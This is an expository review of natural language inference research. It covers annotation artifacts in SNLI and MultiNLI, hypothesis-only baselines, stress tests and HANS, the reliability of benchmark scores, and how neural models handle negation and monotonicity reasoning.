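# Negation, numbers and sentence structure in natural language inference, and why debiasing alone does not repair them

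## The inference task and the shortcuts in its training data

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise counts as true, and the hypothesis gets one of three labels: entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because the answer is easy to score and, even for two short sentences, can depend on word meaning, negation, number, word order or a quantifier such as "all" or "some".

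High scores on the task are a poor guide to those abilities. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small model to 89.3% accuracy on a standard NLI test. Models of this kind still had trouble with negation and numbers, even after training meant to discourage reliance on surface cues. The problem starts with how people built the training data.

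Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. Dogs are animals and fields are outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. It may well be true, but the premise mentions neither puppies nor a stick.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the same dogs cannot run and sit at once.

### How people wrote the data

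These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), the first English NLI dataset large enough to train neural networks well. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received captions of photographs, but not the photographs themselves. For each caption they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, each new caption became a hypothesis, and each pair was labelled according to the instruction the worker had followed. This produced 570,152 pairs, with the three labels in nearly equal shares. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of those at least three of five votes agreed.

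When both sentences describe one photograph, a worker can usually assume that they are about the same things. Without that assumption, many labels would be arbitrary. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, and the pair is neutral if there may be two. The labels therefore record what an ordinary reader would conclude about a scene, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

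But captions describe visible scenes, so they rarely mention beliefs, possibilities or the past. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept the three-sentence procedure but changed the source text. Its Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) takes premises from ten genres, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Five of the genres supply the 392,702 training pairs, and the other five appear only in development and test data. Negation occurs in 31% of MultiNLI's development pairs, compared with 5% of SNLI's.

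Of the MultiNLI pairs with negation, 48% are contradictions, whereas an even spread over the labels would give about a third. Williams and colleagues found that the three models they tested did slightly better on the pairs with negation than on the rest, and suspected that the models were using negation as a sign of contradiction.

### What the hypothesis gives away

A worker who needs a false sentence can quickly write one by negating the caption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a worker who was shown a caption about a boy in a large pool and wrote "Nobody is in a pool." The label is correct, but the words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, and all of those hypotheses are contradictions. A model trained on this data can label them all correctly without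 using the premise.

Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts. For a model they are shortcuts, surface cues that predict the label without the reasoning that the task is meant to require. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for them by scoring every word against every label with pointwise mutual information:

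PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The score is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because many photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to have general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones had words that add detail, such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "because". Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose dog example uses "animals" and "outdoors" for the true caption and adds a purpose, catching a stick, for the possible one. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

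To measure how well these cues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs and never receives the premise. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so without such cues the model should score about 33%. Always choosing the most common label gives 34% to 35%. The classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for the genres in the training data and 52.3% for the others.

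They then split each test set into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong, and ran three leading models of the time on both. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since a pair whose wording is unusual for its label may be harder for other reasons. Still, a good share of the overall score came from pairs that a model can label correctly without the premise.

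Deleting the easy pairs can create new shortcuts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Models also learn useful facts from the easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the cues across the labels.

Replacing the workers with language models does not help either. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 repeatedly used the phrase "swimming in a pool" to make captions false; it appears more than 10,000 times in a training set with roughly 45,000 contradictions. This suggests that the problem lies more in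 the procedure than in hurried or careless workers, because any person or program that has to write many thousands of false sentences on demand will fall into habits.

Some newer datasets appear to contain fewer shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests cultural knowledge of Southeast Asia, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below chance. But these scores come from general instruction-tuned models, and a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses would be a stricter test.

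### Which cues the models use

A hypothesis-only score measures how well a model can predict a dataset's labels without the premise, not whether a model that has the premise ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a pretrained network from 2019 that they fine-tuned on SNLI. It scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the full pair. They then picked pairs that a weaker model could solve by cues and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding it in a desert. Changing the premise so that she rides the ox in the Sahara turns the contradiction into an entailment.

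RoBERTa followed the change in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label switches, but in only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The model therefore used the premise, though less reliably for some switches than for others. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign but does not prove that a model trained on full inputs ignores the premise. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks and datasets, found that such models may still rely on cues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

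*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) tests which cues models use on MultiNLI, and how much, by editing cues out of sentence pairs and measuring how far the models' predictions move. The method has four steps.

1. A language model reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that comes out true or false for any pair.
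2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the sample pick out the patterns that go with a particular label. Ten made the final list.
3. The language model rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. A second language model checks the label.
4. The classifier labels both versions. If it relied on the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall.

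They ran the test on RoBERTa and on BERT, an older pretrained network of the same type. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. In the table below, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association. The next column gives the average change in the label's probability after the edit, in percentage points.

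| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Models relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
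| "No" or "none" in the hypothesis after "there", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Shared words affect these models more than negation does, although negation gets more attention in the literature. The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with a label of all ten, yet Ravuru and Srivastava count it as unused. They take this as a sign that a model need not use a cue that is present in its training data. That is true in general, and the three patterns that BERT uses but RoBERTa does not are good evidence for it. The last row is weak evidence, because only 27 edited pairs were available and the drop of 7.4 points is about as large as the one for negation words. With so few pairs, the test would probably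 have missed a real effect of that size.

The other figures are approximate too, and may be too high or too low. When several patterns occur in one pair, the edit removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone. Some edits also remove less than they seem to. In one pair, the hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The rewritten version uses "cannot" and "unknown", and counts as free of negation only because the code lists "can't" but not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in any form would treat the two versions almost the same, so the measured effect would be too small.

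These findings concern networks of modest size fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which learn the cues from its labels. A larger model that answers from a prompt, without that fine-tuning, may not rely on them.

### Overlap, scope and direction

The strongest cue in the table is lexical overlap, the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common. High overlap often goes with entailment, because repeating part of the premise is an easy way to write a true sentence, but it does not guarantee entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow because it reverses who paid whom.

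MultiNLI does little to correct the error. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found that the overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong one in 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can account for these pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, without giving up the first.

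Knowing that a sentence contains "not" is of little use without knowing its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "A man who is not wearing a hat is singing", "not" applies only to wearing the hat, so the sentence entails "A man is singing". In "The man wearing a hat is not singing", it applies to the singing, so the sentence contradicts "The man is singing". Quantifiers also have scope.

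Negation and quantifiers also determine whether a sentence entails the result of replacing one of its words with a broader or narrower one. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, use the example "All workers joined for a French dinner." It entails "All workers joined for a dinner", which replaces "French dinner" with the more general "dinner". A position that allows this is upward entailing. The sentence also entails "All new workers joined for a French dinner", which replaces "workers" with the more specific "new workers". A position that allows this is downward entailing. In symbols, let *f* be the sentence with a gap in it, and suppose every *x* is a *y*. The gap is upward entailing if *f(x)* entails *f(y)*, and downward entailing if *f(y)* entails *f(x)*.

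The direction of entailment depends on the operator and the position. "Some" is upward entailing in both its positions and "no" is downward entailing in both, while "exactly three" allows neither kind of swap. Putting one downward operator inside the scope of another reverses the direction again. For example, "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", so the position after "all" is now upward entailing. To get such pairs right, a model has to work out which operator governs which part of the sentence, which it can't do from a list of give-away words.

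### One wrong answer, two faults

The correct label for the premise "No workers joined for a French dinner" and the hypothesis "No workers joined for a dinner" is neutral, because some workers may have joined for a Chinese dinner. Two models could both answer entailment.

Model A relies on a wrong cue, which is that all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise. Model B doesn't rely on overlap and handles word order correctly, but it lacks a skill. It generalises from "French dinner" to "dinner", which would be valid after "some", because it has never learned that "no" reverses the direction of inference. Real models have the same gap. According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), models trained on MultiNLI, where downward inferences are rare, tend to treat every position as upward entailing and so give the opposite label in downward ones.

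The two faults need different repairs. Training that discourages reliance on overlap may change model A's answer, though not necessarily to the right one, because A may not have learned what "no" does either. That training does not teach model B what "no" does. Both models give the same answer to the dinner pair, so telling them apart requires a pair that they answer differently. On the doctor and actor pair, for example, model A again answers entailment, while model B answers correctly.

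## How behavioural tests isolate a skill

A behavioural test is a set of inputs that isolates one skill. Researchers score only the model's answers, so the same test works for any model. The hard part is finding inputs on which a model with the skill and a model with a shortcut give different answers, as models A and B do on the doctor and actor pair.

### From 100 errors to six stress tests

The best-known tests of negation and numbers in NLI come from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first took 100 errors from the best sentence encoder for MultiNLI at the time, a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and sorted them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12%, antonyms for 5% and numbers or quantifiers for 4%.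 Another 26% had no visible cause. In one negation error, the premise was that enthusiasm for a Broadway production is dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model labelled the pair a contradiction, although the hypothesis follows from the premise.

Most MultiNLI pairs contain no quantities, so the model had few chances to get one wrong. The small share of errors involving numbers therefore does not show that the model was good with them.

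Naik and colleagues then wrote programs that generate thousands of pairs for six of these problems:

- Competence tests require a skill. There is one for antonyms and one for numbers.
- Distraction tests add irrelevant words to existing pairs. They cover negation, word overlap and a mismatch in length.
- The noise test puts a spelling error into the hypothesis.

A number item takes four steps.

1. The program picks a sentence from a collection of algebra problems. The sentence must contain a number and name a person, place or organisation. One such sentence, slightly shortened, is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement."
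2. For an entailed hypothesis, it changes the number and adds "less than" if the new number is higher or "more than" if it is lower. Here 350 becomes 750, which gives "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement."
3. For a contradiction, it either changes the number and adds nothing, as in "Tim has 400 pounds of cement", or keeps the number and adds one of the phrases, as in "Tim has more than 350 pounds of cement."
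4. For a neutral pair, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

This produced 7,596 pairs, split equally among the three labels. Three people checked a sample of 100. At least two of them agreed with the program's label on 91% of the sample, and they considered 98% of it trivial for a human.

In the simpler negation test, the program appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data. One hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The added phrase is a tautology, meaning it is true in every situation. The new hypothesis is therefore true exactly when the original is, so the correct label stays the same. The word overlap test works the same way with "and true is true".

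### What the scores measure

Naik and colleagues ran the tests on four published encoders and three simple baselines. Six of these seven models were neural, and they scored between 21% and 31% on the number test, below the 33% expected from random guessing. The same six had scored between 64% and 74% on MultiNLI.

A score below chance means that something pushes a model towards wrong answers. Naik and colleagues examined the 4,337 errors shared by the best and worst of these models. In 1,703 of them the models labelled a neutral pair as an entailment, and in 1,695 they labelled a contradiction as one, presumably because the two sentences share nearly all their words. Most of the remaining errors were entailed pairs labelled as contradictions. MultiNLI's workers often used "more than" and "less than" to write false sentences, so these phrases had probably become a cue for contradiction as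 well. The scores are good evidence that the models followed such cues, but weaker evidence about whether a model could compare 350 with 750 without misleading cues.

On the negation test, accuracy fell by an average of about 22 points across all seven systems and about 25 points across the four published encoders. The encoder from the error analysis fell the most, from 74% to 40%.

Naik and colleagues found that the models gave more false neutrals on the negation test but no more false contradictions. If the models had treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, false contradictions should have increased. The appended phrase contains words that the premise lacks, which lowers the overlap between the sentences, and these models tended to answer neutral when overlap was low. The word overlap test supports this explanation. Its phrase contains no negation, yet the seven systems lost 16.5 points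 on average, about three quarters of the drop on the negation test.

The negation test therefore measures how easily a model is distracted more than how well it understands negation. A model can score perfectly by ignoring the last five words, even if it cannot interpret "not" in "The man is not singing."

### Three types of test

The number test checks whether a model labels new pairs correctly, while the negation test checks whether it keeps its answer when an irrelevant phrase is added. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) named these two designs and added a third. Its method, CheckList, borrows from software testing. Users list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and try to write tests of all three types for each ability.

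- A **minimum functionality test** is a collection of simple cases with known answers. The number test is an example.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that should leave the answer as it was. The negation stress test is an example.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Suppose the premise "Two dogs are running" becomes "No dogs are running", and the hypothesis is "Some animals are running." The probability of entailment should fall.

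Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they also work on unlabelled text. But a model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, which is a good reason to combine different types of test.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to language tasks other than NLI, but one of their results shows why a test of negation also needs sentences without negation. They gave sentiment classifiers neutral sentences containing "not", such as "This aircraft is not private". A commercial model from Microsoft got 40% of these wrong, and BERT got 98% wrong. On neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian", Microsoft's model made no errors, which suggests that negation caused its errors on the first set. BERT still got 95% wrong. It hardly ever gave a neutral answer, so its errors on the negated sentences are weak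 evidence about how it handles negation.

The form of the negation matters too. Microsoft's model failed on 19% of sentences like "The food is not poor", but on all sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A test with only one of these forms would have been misleading about how the model handles negation in general.

### HANS: word overlap against syntax

McCoy and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a test set for lexical overlap. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) covers three rules of thumb that a model could learn from MultiNLI. Each rule has five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The table shows BERT's accuracy on both halves.

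| Rule: the premise entails… | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it (constituent) | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

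The vocabulary rules out some other explanations. Any of the nouns can plausibly be the subject of the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." For templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction the template needs.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these pairs. A model that always answers entailment scores 50%. BERT, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI, averaged 55% over the six groups. The scores for the separate groups show that it was following the rules almost everywhere, although its average was close to what guessing would give. The results also varied within a single rule. When the premise was "The actor and the doctor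 saw the artist", BERT rejected hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" 39% of the time, but it never rejected a plain swap of subject and object.

People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they don't fail in this way. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The result for BERT still holds. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained it in 2026 without any debiasing, it scored 52% on HANS and 10% on the overlap pairs where the rule fails. Much larger models do better. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025), GPT-4o scored 88% on HANS and 78% on the stress tests with eight solved SNLI examples in its prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% and 80%. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

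### A gap in the data or a limit of the model

A model may fail a test because its training data contained too few examples of the phenomenon, or because a model of that type cannot learn it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to tell these causes apart. The method fine-tunes a trained model on a small sample from the challenge set, then measures it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. The paper distinguishes three outcomes.

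1. The model catches up on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy. The training data probably had a gap.
2. Neither score changes much. The model itself is probably the obstacle.
3. The original accuracy falls. The two datasets pull in different directions, perhaps because one has shortcuts or label frequencies that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five of the six stress tests with two pre-BERT networks. They saw the first outcome on the negation and word overlap tests, where 100 examples were enough for one of the networks to close more than 90% of the gap with little harm to its MultiNLI accuracy. They saw the second on spelling errors and length mismatch, where training barely helped.

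The number test gave the third outcome. One network closed the entire gap after 100 examples and the other after 750, but both became substantially worse on MultiNLI. No network learns arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier route and found one. Three rules label 82% of the test correctly without comparing any numbers:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction.
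- If a particular one of the two sentences contains such a phrase, answer neutral.
- If only the other sentence contains one, answer entailment.

The rules work because of how the program builds the items. It adds a phrase to one sentence of every entailed pair, makes every neutral pair by swapping the two sentences of an entailed pair, and leaves about half of the contradictions without a phrase. Nearly all of the 18% of items that the rules get wrong are contradictions with a phrase. A low score on this test therefore shows that a model relies on misleading cues, but a model trained on similar items may score highly only because it has learned new ones.

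The negation result shows that MultiNLI contained nothing like the appended phrase and that a network can quickly learn to disregard it, but not that the network learned anything about negation. A model that Naik and colleagues trained on the phrase failed again as soon as they switched to "green is not red".

The second outcome is also open to doubt, since a model that doesn't improve after 1,000 examples might improve after 30,000. Other evidence about the model can help here. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on examples that swapped the two. They conclude that BERT probably had the information, but that training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

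The method also works on more recent networks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applies it to RoBERTa on inferences from tables. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model improved on altered test items but lost accuracy on the original ones, which is again the third outcome.

### What makes a score trustworthy

A test score is easier to interpret if we know what a model could score without the skill. The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. Every item in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model that always answers "contradiction" scores 100%, and a model that relies on word overlap can score 0%. Neither score is strong evidence of how well the model understands antonyms.

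The next check is to test a model that sees only the hypothesis. According to counts by Liu and colleagues, checking just one of the two sentences for "more than" or "less than" is enough to get about two thirds of the labels right on the number test. This can't be seen from the label distribution, because the three labels are equally common.

These checks matter for current models too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test items and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept:

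R = 100 · (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Models that answered without writing out any reasoning kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled strong models. To find out why, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text that was newer than the models' training data. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. All eight large models they tested kept more accuracy on the imitations. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, a change that also removes "no" and "not". The models were therefore using the cues, but they also did well without them, scoring 93% to 98% on the intact items that lacked them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis with every result of this kind and, where possible, testing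 on items newer than the training data.

They also found that altered input can push a model towards a single answer. When the input had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance when measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for its preference for that label.

A test can compare models reliably only up to the level of human agreement with its labels. If people accept only 91% of the labels, as in the sample from the number test, a model that scores 95% is not necessarily better than one that scores 90%. That level also depends on who checks the labels. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of their 200 crowd workers for getting simple control questions wrong, and the remaining 95 were still far less accurate than the linguists.

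Finally, a test needs enough items to support the difference that someone claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy in 95% of cases. Suppose two models score 85% and 87% on the same 2,000 items. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the uncertainty in the difference is about ±2.2 points, so the 2-point gap could be chance. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because they tend to find the same items hard. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty falls to about ±1.5 points, and the gap is probably real.

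Many sets are too small for such comparisons. The diagnostic set of the GLUE benchmark has 1,104 pairs covering about twenty phenomena, according to the survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025). That is roughly 50 pairs for each phenomenon, and a score of 80% on 50 pairs has an uncertainty of ±11 points. Small tests miss real differences, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that they often exaggerate the differences that do reach significance.

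Generating thousands of items from a few templates only partly solves this problem, because a model tends to get all the items from one template right or wrong together. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured the effect by training the same model ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting values and the order of its training data. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if the model gets item *i* right and 0 if not. The variance of the accuracy over the runs has two parts:

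Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs *i* < *j*

Accuracy varies between runs partly because results on items change independently and partly because they change together. BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MultiNLI and 1.51 on HANS, where it would have been only 0.10 if the results had changed independently. On the number test, the standard deviation was 3.76 points, compared with 0.33 for independent changes, and single runs differed by as much as 10 points. More varied items reduce this variation. In EQUATE, a later test of quantities, the standard deviation was 0.66 points on natural text and 3.47 on synthetic text. *ConjNLI* (2020), a varied test of sentences with "and", "or" and similar words, reports 0.59 for RoBERTa.

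Scores on a single template can vary widely between training runs of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development data, but on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped they ranged from 0% to 66%. If someone trains a model once with a new method and once without it, a 30-point gain on such pairs may be due entirely to variation between runs.

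## Negation

A model judging a pair that contains a negation has to detect the negating word, find its scope, and reverse the inferences inside that scope. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The phrase "and false is not true" from the stress tests checks none of these steps.

The simplest thing a model must do with negation is notice the negating word. "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" entails "The lot had been vacant" but contradicts "The lot had not been vacant", and the two hypotheses differ only in the word "not". English has many other ways to negate. Tan and Blanco (2026) compiled 214 of them in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable" and "careless"; 36 other single words, such as "without" and "few"; and 11 longer expressions, such as "no longer" and "rather than". Spelling alone doesn't reliably identify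 a negative prefix, because "atypical" and "attention" both begin with "a" but only "atypical" is negative.

It is harder to determine a negation's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" entails "She felt utterly betrayed" with or without "not", because "not" applies only to "for the first time". "She didn't promise to help him" is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", because she may have promised nothing.

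Even a "not" attached to the main verb may deny only a detail. "Cloning does not happen naturally" suggests that cloning does happen, by artificial means. In *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations*, Hossain, Holman and colleagues (2022) had annotators read 4,472 negated verbs in ordinary text, and 67.1% of them conveyed that the event had occurred. Readers would normally draw some of these conclusions even though the text does not logically entail them, so the right NLI label can depend on how strictly the annotators read.

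Inside the scope of a negation, the direction of inference reverses. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the opposite inference is neutral. Without "not", the two labels would swap. A second negation undoes the reversal. "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" leaves open whether it was a racehorse, just as "The cowboy fell off a horse" does. The direction reverses only if an odd number of negations apply to the word that changes.

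### Negations that a model can ignore

The standard datasets seldom require any of this. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic negation detector over several large collections of English. It found negation in 23% to 30% of the sentences in reviews, conversations and books, but in only 1.2% of those in SNLI. The figure for RTE, an older and much smaller set of inference pairs, was 7.2%. MultiNLI, at 22.6%, is close to ordinary English. (The shares of pairs with a negation are higher, because it can be in either sentence.)

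Hossain and colleagues read 100 pairs with negation from each of three datasets and checked whether deleting the negation would change the label. The label would stay the same in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 76% of the RTE pairs. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man with no shirt performs with a baton, and the hypothesis that he is doing things with it follows whether or not he is wearing a shirt. In MultiNLI, the negation was irrelevant in about 80% of the entailed and neutral pairs but in only 24% of the contradictions, which fits the workers' habit of negating a sentence to make it false.

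A model can therefore score well on these pairs without understanding negation. RoBERTa scored 88.0% on MultiNLI's development pairs with negation and 87.9% on the full development set.

To make negation matter more often, Hossain and colleagues wrote new pairs:

1. They drew 500 pairs at random from each of the three datasets.
2. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise and of the hypothesis.
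3. They combined the old and new sentences into three further pairs: one with a negated premise, one with a negated hypothesis and one with both. This gave 4,500 new pairs.
4. Two people labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

People had to label the negated pairs because the original label does not determine the new ones. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". Negating the premise makes the pair neutral, negating the hypothesis makes it a contradiction, and negating both makes it neutral.

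The table shows the accuracy of models trained on each original dataset. The second column is the score for always giving the most common label in the new pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Most common label, new pairs | RoBERTa, original pairs | RoBERTa, new pairs | BERT, original pairs | BERT, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 78.9% | 75.8% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 57.6% |
| SNLI | 56.5% | 91.6% | 51.9% | 89.9% | 44.4% |
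| MultiNLI | 39.3% | 87.9% | 66.7% | 83.2% | 63.9% |

On the RTE and SNLI pairs, both models did worse than they would have by always giving the same answer. Even these scores may overstate how well the models handle negation. In samples of the new pairs, the negation was still irrelevant in 42% to 56% of cases, so a model that ignored it could get many of them right. However, people agreed least about the labels of the MultiNLI pairs, so debatable labels may account for some of the drop in scores there.

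Hossain and colleagues then added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. RoBERTa's score rose from 52% to 75% on the SNLI pairs but only from 64% to 67% on the MultiNLI pairs, which are longer and more varied.

Other language tasks show the same pattern. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight more datasets, and seven had clearly fewer negations than general English. The closest to NLI is QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. Of its validation items with negation, 97.7% would keep their label if the negation were removed. RoBERTa's F1 score, which takes both missed cases and false alarms into account, was 0.92 on those items and 0.67 on the others. But there are only about 20 others, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The better evidence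 is that in all five datasets with both kinds of negation, RoBERTa did worse when the negation affected the label than when it didn't.

### Reversed inferences

Adding "not" to a sentence tests several abilities at once. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) isolated one of them, recognizing that negation reverses the direction of entailment, with a dataset called MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one, such as "flowers" with "plants". Each replacement gives two pairs, one in each direction, of which one is entailment and the other neutral. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,202 have the noun in the scope of "not" and 1,476 have no negation that affects it. All the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words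 cannot be the cause of errors.

BERT, trained on SNLI, scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it, where guessing would give 50%. To score that low, the model has to identify which noun is more general and then draw the inference in the wrong direction almost every time, as if "not" were absent. Model B in the French dinner example has the same fault. An older network, ESIM, showed it less strongly, scoring 86.6% without negation and 39.4% with it.

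SNLI has only 38 pairs with negation in both sentences, so BERT had few examples to learn from. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, barely changed the results, probably because few of those pairs depend on a reversed inference.

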